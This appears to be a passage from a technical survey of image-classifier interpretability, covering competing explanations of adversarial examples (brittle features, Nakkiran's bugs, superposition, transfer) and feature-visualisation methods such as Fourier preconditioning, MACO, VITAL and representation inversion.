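The next-class version is the more demanding test because every visible cue in its training images points to the wrong answer. A network that learned to recognise wings would call the aeroplanes in the test set automobiles. Only the perturbation connects the training images labelled "automobile" with real automobiles, yet the new network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It gave the next-class answer for only 16.2% of the test images.

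As a control, Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with a robustly trained network, one trained on inputs perturbed against it. A new network trained on the resulting next-class data got only 5.8% of ordinary test images right and gave the next-class answer for 65.5%. Small perturbations therefore don't always teach a network about the target class, though they did when they came from a network that used brittle patterns.

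"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports an attempt to remove the brittle patterns from the training data. The method, representation inversion, started from an unrelated training image and adjusted it until its activations in a robustly trained network matched those of the image it would replace. A network given ordinary training on the new images classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. An ordinary network trained on the original images got 4.5% under the same attack. When the replacement images were built from an ordinary network's activations instead, accuracy under attack was only 0.8%. The training procedure hardly changed across these comparisons, so the data must account for much of the difference. However, the robust network that supplied the activations had needed adversarial training.

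### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to this work in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the random-label version. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.1. Random labels have no correlation with the feature, but the attack moves each image slightly towards its new label, creating a correlation of 0.1. A new network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from that correlation. Goh calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

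A small shift in the robust feature can't explain the result when each image is relabelled as the next class. For a dog relabelled as a cat, the feature moves from −1 to −0.9, so it still points to "dog". Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this was one of the main reasons they included the next-class version.

Goh (2019) separately objected to the formal definition, showing in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that such mixtures couldn't have produced their result, because the attack would have reversed only the useless part and the new network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

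Eric Wallace suggested that training on the relabelled images simply distils one network into another. He showed that networks can also learn from images that another network has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiment works between different architectures, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's weights. They argued that if it is acquiring the old network's features instead, that explanation is the same as their own hypothesis.

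The most damaging reply to any claim that all adversarial examples are features came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed perturbations that fool one network while leaving others alone. Each step of his search lowered the loss of the target network $f$ on the wrong label $t$, and also lowered the average loss of ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct label $y$:

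$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

He then tried the perturbed images on a freshly trained network, and repeated the next-class experiment with them.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | New training: true labels | New training: next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
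| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave the true label or the next-class label on ordinary test images. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned from the visible content and almost never gave the true label. His perturbations fool the target network as reliably as PGD's but contain hardly anything another network can use.

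The rows for ordinary PGD also weaken Engstrom and colleagues' claim that the new network follows the brittle patterns more than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's L-infinity version, the network followed the visible patterns more often (40.4% against 23.7%). He used a smaller network than they did and, in the L2 version, allowed perturbations five times as large. The preference evidently depends on the set-up, but PGD's perturbations carried usable information in every version.

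Nakkiran also built a dataset with no brittle patterns. The images are almost completely white or black, with pixel values near 1 or −1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that averages the pixels withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, despite having 3,072 inputs. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin (2016) had earlier suggested in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that overfitting can tilt a boundary until it lies close to the data.

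Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. They still claim that fixing such bugs won't remove the vulnerability, because some adversarial examples rely on patterns that help the network classify ordinary images. Both sides' experiments support this narrower claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights.

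### Features that share directions

The data account doesn't describe what happens inside a network when a perturbation succeeds. The superposition account tries to. Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and represents $M$ features. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$, so the layer's activity is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i v_i$$

To read off feature $j$, we take the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$. Since $v_j \cdot v_j = 1$, this gives

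$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as having more features than dimensions, so that some directions overlap, while still being able to recover each feature's activation approximately.

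Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Suppose feature $j$ has an overlap of 0.1 with each of a hundred other features. If one of these is fully active, with an activation of 1, it adds 0.1 to the reading for $j$. An attacker who raises all hundred by 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as if feature $j$ were fully active. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with overlaps between features in place of weights on pixels.

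The conditions for superposition are common in real networks. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

### The best attack on a small network

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. Each class has one or more inputs between 0 and 1 that count as evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the inputs to $h = W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then computes the logits $z = W_d h$. Row $c$ of $W_d$, written $w_c$, is the readout direction for class $c$. Because the task has an explicit rule, the researchers could recalculate the correct answer after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

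The best attack follows from two lines of algebra. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, an attacker wants to raise $z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e \delta = \delta \cdot W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

For a fixed L2 length, a dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so the best perturbation satisfies

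$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Take five classes with one input each and a two-dimensional layer. Space the class directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and let the network write and read each class along the same direction. Class $c$ then has the direction $(\cos 72c^\circ, \sin 72c^\circ)$. For an attack from class 0 to class 1, the difference $w_1 - w_0$ is $(-0.69, 0.95)$. Its dot products with the five directions give the change to each input, up to a common scale:

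$$\delta \propto (-0.69,\; 0.69,\; 1.12,\; 0,\; -1.12)$$

The attack lowers the evidence for class 0, the old answer, and raises the evidence for class 1, the new one. But it changes the inputs for classes 2 and 4 even more, and these two inputs account for 72% of the perturbation's squared length. Class 2's direction is only 18 degrees from $w_1 - w_0$, and class 4's points almost the opposite way. The input for class 3 doesn't change because class 3's direction is at right angles to $w_1 - w_0$.

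Suppose the input is $(0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, so the correct answer is class 0. A perturbation of length 0.08 in the best direction produces $(0.57, 0.43, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05)$. Class 0 still clearly has the most evidence, so it is still the correct answer, but the network now answers class 1. With interference, a perturbation of length 0.074 is enough to reach the network's decision boundary. Without it, an attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.141, which makes the first two inputs equal at 0.5, where the correct answer is a tie.

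The formula compares only two classes at a time. In this network, a move from class 0 towards class 2 first passes through the region for class 1, so an attack aimed at class 2 must also make class 2 score higher than class 1. Stevinson and colleagues note that attacks on a chosen target can depend on such extra boundaries.

They trained networks with 6, 30 and 90 classes, compressing each to a third as many dimensions, and compared PGD's perturbations with the formula. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.97 for the smallest network to 0.92 for the largest, compared with 0 for random directions. This agreement is unsurprising, because in a linear network the formula is just the input gradient of $z_k - z_j$, and PGD follows gradients.

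The experiments that removed the overlap are more convincing. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned class directions at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested. In another experiment, the researchers kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. The task contains no hidden predictive patterns, so overlap was enough to create the vulnerability here.

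### Evidence from image classifiers

In a vision transformer, many non-linear layers separate the pixels from the final class directions. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits and varied its width. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they calculated two values for each class $c$. The first was the dot product of the perturbation with the input gradient of the class's logit, which estimates how much the attack changes that logit. The second was $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, which depends only on the final layer's weights. They then correlated the two values across all classes except $s$ and $t$, which would have inflated the correlation.

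| Bottleneck width ÷ number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images, CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The trend matches the prediction, but the highest figure should be interpreted cautiously. At a ratio of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 network represents ten classes in only two dimensions. Both lists come from multiplying the same ten class directions by a two-dimensional vector, which limits how much they can differ. That network also classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten dimensions for ten classes, accuracy was 89.3% but the correlation was only 0.16, so the class directions explained little about which other classes an attack affected.

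A bottleneck can also arise during training. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to confine activations to fewer directions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it in CIFAR-10 transformers with no added bottleneck, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tried to show that changing superposition changes adversarial vulnerability, and vice versa. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active together, such a network represents more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity and found that vulnerability generally increased with superposition, except for a dip where networks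 arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training then reduced both vulnerability and superposition. The resulting networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18 is indirect, because nobody knows how to measure superposition directly in a real network or change it at will. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and robustly trained ResNet18s and found that the autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. They took this as a sign of less superposition and wrote that they had no other hypothesis. But robust training might make activations simpler, for instance by confining them to fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features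 overlap. Even if Gorton and Lewis's interpretation is right, the experiment shows that robustness affects superposition, not the reverse.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. FGSM raised it only to 128. They attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack.

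Some researchers take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues are more cautious and conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with plenty of capacity. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s supports the conclusion that superposition isn't necessary, because FGSM fooled it even though it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

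### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often causes errors in others with different architectures or training data. This is hard to explain by accidents of one network's training.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. They generated adversarial digits with a deep network and showed them to the linear softmax classifier and the RBF network. When both the deep network and the linear classifier were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The gap supports the idea of a shared linear component, but Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this component doesn't explain every transferred mistake.

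On the data account, attacks transfer because networks learn the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make their next-class images, then trained five architectures on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on ordinary test images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

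The superposition account adds a condition. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, with $W_e' = QW_e$ and $w_c' = Qw_c$ for a rotation $Q$, then the rotation cancels:

$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$$

The two networks therefore have the same best attack, even though their activations look different. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which input features tended to be active together in their artificial task. Networks tend to arrange these features in ways that reduce interference, so stronger correlations in the data leave fewer possible arrangements. With independent inputs, separately trained networks learned different arrangements and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When all the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together,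 the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

This brings the superposition and data accounts closer together. Correlations in the data shape the overlaps, and similar overlaps allow attacks to transfer. The accounts still differ over what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the data and the permitted perturbations, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

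### Reading a perturbation as evidence

If the linear account is right, a perturbation mostly reflects the network's local weights. An FGSM perturbation shows only the signs of those weights, so it doesn't show which pixels mattered most. It also need not look like anything recognisable, as with the classifier of 3s and 7s.

According to the data account, a pattern that looks like noise may contain real information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues warn that explanation methods that favour natural-looking images can hide features the network uses. But Nakkiran's examples show that a perturbation can fool a network almost every time without containing anything useful, so it is just as easy to mistake a meaningless pattern for a useful feature. We can't tell the two cases apart by looking at the perturbation, but we might be able to by testing it on freshly trained networks. If it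 fools them too, it probably reflects something they all learned from the data.

Superposition makes even a readable perturbation easy to misinterpret. In the five-class network, someone who read the perturbation literally would conclude that the network recognises class 1 partly by evidence for class 2 and a lack of evidence for class 4. This correctly describes how the scores respond, but evidence for class 2 is irrelevant to whether class 1 has more evidence than class 0. The network responds to it only because five directions have to fit into two dimensions. To discover this, a researcher would have to examine the class directions inside the network.

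## How does input optimisation show what a unit responds to?

Activation maximisation can start from random noise and produce a picture that strongly activates the chosen unit. Without constraints on the search, the picture usually looks like noise to a person. Researchers have found many ways to constrain the search, and all of them add information to the picture that didn't come from the network.

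### The objective and the loop

Most versions of the search maximise a unit's activation $h(x)$ minus a penalty $R(x)$ on unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; h(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The program starts from noise, computes the gradient of this expression with respect to the pixels, takes a small step of size $\eta$ along it, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \big(h(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

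Fleuret does this in about a dozen lines of code for the "paper towel" logit of VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. His program starts from faint random noise and takes 250 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. It then rescales the brightness values to make the picture visible.

The choice of $h$ determines what the optimised image shows. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly maximises whole channels, where a channel is the same detector applied at every position in the image. DeepDream, a variant from 2015, maximises the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer. The gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation, so a unit with activation 3 has three times as much influence on the image as an equally sensitive unit with activation 1. DeepDream therefore strengthens whatever the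 layer already detects in the starting image. In a photograph of clouds, for example, a shape that faintly resembles a dog can become plainly dog-like.

### Why the search produces noise

Without a penalty, Olah and colleagues got images full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Part of the reason is that a classifier only learns to tell classes apart on its training images, and nothing in ordinary training lowers its scores for images that nobody would ever photograph. Fleuret compares this to guessing a person's sex from their height. A height of three metres would suggest a man even more strongly than two metres, so a search for the height that most strongly suggests a man would return one that is practically impossible.

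The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Suppose a layer adds up brightness over windows three pixels wide, spaced two pixels apart. Every second pixel falls in two windows, and the pixels in between fall in one. The gradient of the total therefore alternates between 1 and 2 from pixel to pixel, so gradient ascent draws fine stripes even though the layer only measures brightness. Olah and colleagues think layers like this are an important cause of the noise, but say they don't fully understand the noise. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial perturbations.

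### Penalties and random shifts

One way to reduce noise in the optimised image is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation of an image is, in its simplest form, the sum of the absolute values of these differences. In a row of 100 pixels, one sharp edge from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. A faint pattern that alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 has 99 differences of 0.1, which add up to 9.9, so its penalty is much larger than the edge's. Squaring the differences instead gives 1 for the edge and 0.99 for the pattern, so softening real edges can then lower the penalty about as much as removing noise.

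Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Suppose that at each step the gradient adds $g$ to the strength of a wave of light and dark stripes, and the blur then keeps a fraction $k$ of the total. The strength settles at $gk/(1-k)$. A fine wave that loses 10% in each blur settles at $9g$, while a broad one that loses 0.1% settles at $999g$. Blurring also weakens legitimate edges, so some researchers have used a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers and got clearer pictures than earlier work.

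Another method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so the search favours patterns that activate the unit in many positions. If the alternating pattern raises the activation when it lines up with the network's weights, a shift of one pixel swaps its light and dark pixels, and the shifted pattern lowers the activation by about as much as the original raised it. Its average effect over random shifts is therefore close to zero. A shape 50 pixels wide hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so it keeps most of its effect.

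These remedies are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to an autoencoder's latents, using random transformations and penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

### Searching in Fourier space

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has an amplitude, which measures how strong the stripes are, and a phase, which gives their position. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones.

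Olah and colleagues search over the strengths of these waves instead of over pixels. The program stores numbers $z$ and builds the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $w$ gives broad waves larger weights than fine ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weight takes effect twice, once when the gradient passes back to $z$ and again when the program rebuilds the image. A plain gradient step therefore changes each wave in proportion to $w^2$. If $w$ is one over the frequency, a pattern with 100 waves across the image grows 10,000 times more slowly than a single wave with the same gradient. Adam moves every entry of $z$ by roughly the same amount, so with Adam the ratio is nearer 100.

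Fine patterns can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing the image towards them. The change of coordinates, called preconditioning, affects which of the best images the search reaches first, but not which images are best. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it merely speeds up the search or also leads to different images. The images kept improving when the researchers took exponentially more steps, which suggests that the search never finished. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce noise when they switched off all the other regularisers.

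### One unit, from noise to picture

Olah and colleagues visualised unit 143 of GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer with their standard procedure, which took 2,560 steps in Fourier space with decorrelated colours. At each step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. It then measured the unit's activation and adjusted the waves that make up the image.

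The result for unit 143 has two eyes and edges that curve downwards. Someone who saw only this picture might conclude that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. To check, Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image they calculated a Gram matrix, whose entries record how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

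$$G_{ij} = \sum_{\text{positions}} a_i \, a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ at a given position. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of images. Maximising it along with the activation pushes the images towards different combinations of patterns.

The new images for unit 143 all had a fur-like texture, but some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. Olah and colleagues then looked at dataset examples, which broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur, although it also responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The first picture did show something that activates the unit, but it led to a description that was too narrow.

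Optimising several images with a term that rewards diversity produced several kinds of ball for a unit in mixed5a. Another unit, in mixed4e, responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which are hard to describe as one feature. The images can also be misleading, because the diversity term may add unrelated details, such as eyes, to make them differ.

Activation maximisation, applied to each layer in turn, gives a rough picture of how a network builds up its responses. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, Zhu and Cangelosi found edges and fine textures in the early layers, honeycombs and spirals in the middle ones, and fur-like and eye-like patterns in the later ones. Their images for a vision transformer were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Fleuret's images for VGG16's output classes contain recognisable parts in the wrong number and arrangement. The image for "king crab" has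 legs, but also rectangular shapes that he thinks come from the tables and chairs in restaurant photographs. If he is right, the crab's usual surroundings also raise the network's score for the class.

### Image generators as priors

A penalty on fine patterns uses very little knowledge about photographs. An image generator, which is a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, contains much more. Statisticians call outside knowledge of this kind a prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, searched over the generator's input code $c$ instead of over pixels:

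$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; h(G(c))$$

The generator $G$ and the network under study stay fixed. The gradient passes through the network to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. If the generator can't draw a checkerboard, the part of the pixel gradient that would add one has no effect on the code.

Olah and colleagues report that learned priors produce the most photorealistic visualisations, but it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the generator. Suppose a unit responds only to a dog's nose. A generator trained only on ordinary photographs may be unable to draw a nose without a face, so the picture would also contain eyes and ears that have no effect on the unit.

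*DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text, and searches for a prompt whose images activate the chosen units. An advantage is that the search produces words as well as pictures. But a unit may respond to a texture that no short prompt can describe, and the search is then limited to images that the diffusion model can make from such a prompt.

### Magnitude-constrained optimisation

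Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted clear pictures of large networks without an image generator. They had found that Olah and colleagues' method worked poorly on these networks, however many random transformations they used. The pictures it made for a vision transformer had far more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs have. Their solution, called MACO, fixes the amplitude of every wave at its average in real photographs and searches only over the phases:

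$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[h\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big]$$

Here $r$ is the list of average amplitudes, $\varphi$ the list of phases and $\tau$ a random transformation. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Calculate the amplitude of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average the results to get $r$. The same list works for every later search.
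2. Choose a starting phase for each wave.
3. Build an image from the fixed amplitudes and the current phases.
4. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, then cut out a random part of the image, about 25% on average, and enlarge it.
5. Measure the unit's activation, compute its gradient with respect to the phases, and change the phases to raise it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 256 times in all.

The program also averages the pixel gradients from all the steps. The average shows which areas the search focused on most, and MACO can use it to make the rest of the picture transparent.

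The same waves can form a sharp edge or a vague texture, depending on their phases. Suppose 16 waves each have an amplitude of 1. If all their crests meet at one point, the brightness there is 16, compared with typically about 2.8 when the phases are random.

MACO needs no penalty weight because it keeps the amplitudes of the image's Fourier transform fixed. By a theorem about Fourier transforms, the amplitudes alone determine the sum of the squared pixel values, so every image in the search has the same L2 length. They also determine the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, if we treat opposite edges of the image as neighbours. A penalty on either sum would be the same for every image, so it couldn't affect the search.

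Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 ImageNet classes for each of three networks. They used the FID score, which measures how far the activations of generated images in a separate network are from those of real images, so lower is better. MACO scored 231 against the Fourier method's 250 on one vision transformer, and 313 against 318 on a convolutional network. These gains are modest, and the scores are still far from those of real photographs. MACO had a larger advantage when six other classifiers were tested on the images. For the convolutional network, they identified the class of between 82% and 97% of MACO's images, but only 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. In a separate test, MACO's images also helped human participants more than the Fourier images did.

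For one vision transformer, Fel and colleagues also removed parts of each method one at a time:

| Method | FID (lower is closer to real images) | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO without transparency | 208 | 5.1 |
| MACO without transparency or crops | 299 | 8.2 |
| MACO without transparency, crops or noise | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier method without random transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

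Without the random crops and noise, the search reached more than twice the logit but produced less natural images. The most readable picture of a unit therefore activates it much less than the strongest input does.

Fel and colleagues justify the fixed amplitudes with experiments on human vision, which they take to show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The evidence may be less uniform than they suggest. Guyader and colleagues (2004), whom they cite, state in their title that "rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process". Experiments on human vision also don't establish what matters to a network. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) studies phase inside image classifiers, but what counts as phase differs between networks. In one vision transformer, it is whether an activation is positive or negative. The results therefore don't directly show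 whether fixing the amplitudes of the input image is harmless.

Fixed amplitudes also rule out some pictures. A regular grating puts almost all its energy into one wave, so MACO can't produce one that fills the image, even if the unit responds most to such a grating. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts its searches from real photographs and uses each photograph's own amplitudes. It found MACO's results slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those of other methods, and suggests that MACO is over-constrained in this setting.

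### Matching the activations of real photographs

More recent methods use real images more directly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects reference images and, instead of maximising the unit, searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution. The references for a class logit are random photographs of that class, and those for an inner unit are the image patches that activate it most.

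VITAL compares a channel's activations in the two images by rank, matching the highest value with the highest, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. Suppose the channel has activations of (6, 9, 7, 8) at four positions in the generated image and (0, 9, 1, 0) in a reference image. The target for the generated image is then (0, 9, 0, 1), and the mean squared error is 33.5. To reduce the error, the search keeps the strong response at one position and weakens the others. Older methods tend to fill a picture with copies of the same eye or petal because each copy raises the activation, whereas VITAL penalises copies that real images don't have.

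Matching activations can also reproduce the background of the reference images. If most reference images for a beak detector contain grass, the optimised image will contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit under study. They calculate relevance with an existing method that traces the unit's activation back through the network and divides it among earlier units.

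They checked whether the network that each class picture came from assigned it to the right class. They also tested the pictures with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions.

| Source of images | Right class, ResNet50 | CLIP, ResNet50 images | Right class, ViT-L-32 | CLIP, ViT-L-32 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% | not reported | 65.8% |
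| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | not compatible | not compatible |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |

DeepInversion is an older method that also uses activation statistics. CLIP recognises the images VITAL generates from ResNet50 almost as well as real photographs.

The low scores for MACO are surprising because, in Fel and colleagues' tests, other networks recognised most of the images it made for a similar network. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) also reports much better results with MACO. For each prediction by a ResNet-50, they maximised the six units that contributed most to it, and the network's top answer for the new image was right 92% of the time. The targets, image sizes and settings differ between these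 studies, so I would not treat the table as a general ranking of the methods.

A bigger problem is that much of the content in VITAL's pictures comes from the reference photographs. In the version without relevance weights, the loss for a class picture doesn't include the class's logit, so replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers wouldn't change the picture. The picture shows what earlier layers respond to in photographs of the class, which may include features that don't affect the logit. High CLIP scores can't rule this out, because the reference photographs supply recognisable content.

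Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the balance between natural and strongly activating images as a problem about probabilities. They start from the distribution of natural images $p(x)$ and look for the closest distribution with a required average activation. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ rises with the required average. The peak of $q$ is the image that maximises $s(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. This is the penalised objective from the start of the section, with $R = -\log p$ and $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

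The choice of $\beta$ can greatly change how someone looking at samples from $q$ would describe the same unit. Suppose 90% of images are landscapes with an activation of 0, nearly 10% are dogs with an activation of 4, and one in a billion is a noise pattern with an activation of 20. With $\beta = 1$, about 80% of the images drawn from $q$ are dogs and 7% are noise. With $\beta = 2$, practically all of them are noise.

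Zhou and colleagues draw many samples from $q$ instead of looking for its peak. They use a diffusion model to represent natural images and steer it directly with the activation of a latent in DINOv3, a large vision model. Steering directly avoids DEXTER's reliance on words, but the samples still depend on what the diffusion model has learned.

### Working backwards from activations

Representation inversion uses the same loop, but it searches for an image whose activations match those of a real photograph instead of one that maximises a single activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimised the squared distance between the two sets of activations, plus a penalty on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. They recovered nearly the original photograph from the first few layers of an ImageNet classifier. Later convolutional layers gave fuzzier versions, and the fully connected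 layers near the output gave similar parts in a different arrangement. The late layers therefore keep much of what the photograph contains but lose exact positions and fine detail.

The fuzziness can come from the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a layer records only the average of two neighbouring pixels with values 0.2 and 0.8. Any pair that averages 0.5 would reproduce its output, and the penalty selects (0.5, 0.5). The layer has discarded the contrast between the pixels and the penalty has filled the gap with a smooth patch, so the smoothness isn't evidence of what the layer responds to. A poor reconstruction can also mean that the search failed, so the test is inconclusive unless the activations match closely. If they do match and the pictures still differ, the layer has lost information.

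Fel and colleagues used MACO to invert the penultimate layer of a vision transformer. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) set the target activations in the penultimate layer to zero instead. They wanted a neutral filler for covering parts of photographs, because the usual fillers, such as noise or a flat colour, often led the network to confidently predict a class.

### Separating the prior from the network

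Every prior makes the picture more readable by adding information that did not come from the network. A penalty adds smoothness, MACO's amplitudes add natural contrast, and a generator may add whole faces. A readable picture is therefore weak evidence of what a unit responds to until we know which parts depend on the prior.

The most direct way to check whether a detail comes from the network or the prior is to visualise the same unit under several priors. *Feature Accentuation* does this with pixel, Fourier and MACO versions of one method. If fur appears in all of them, it probably comes from the network, since the priors have little in common that would produce fur. A detail that appears under only one prior may be an artefact of that prior, or the other priors may have suppressed it, as MACO would suppress a regular grating.

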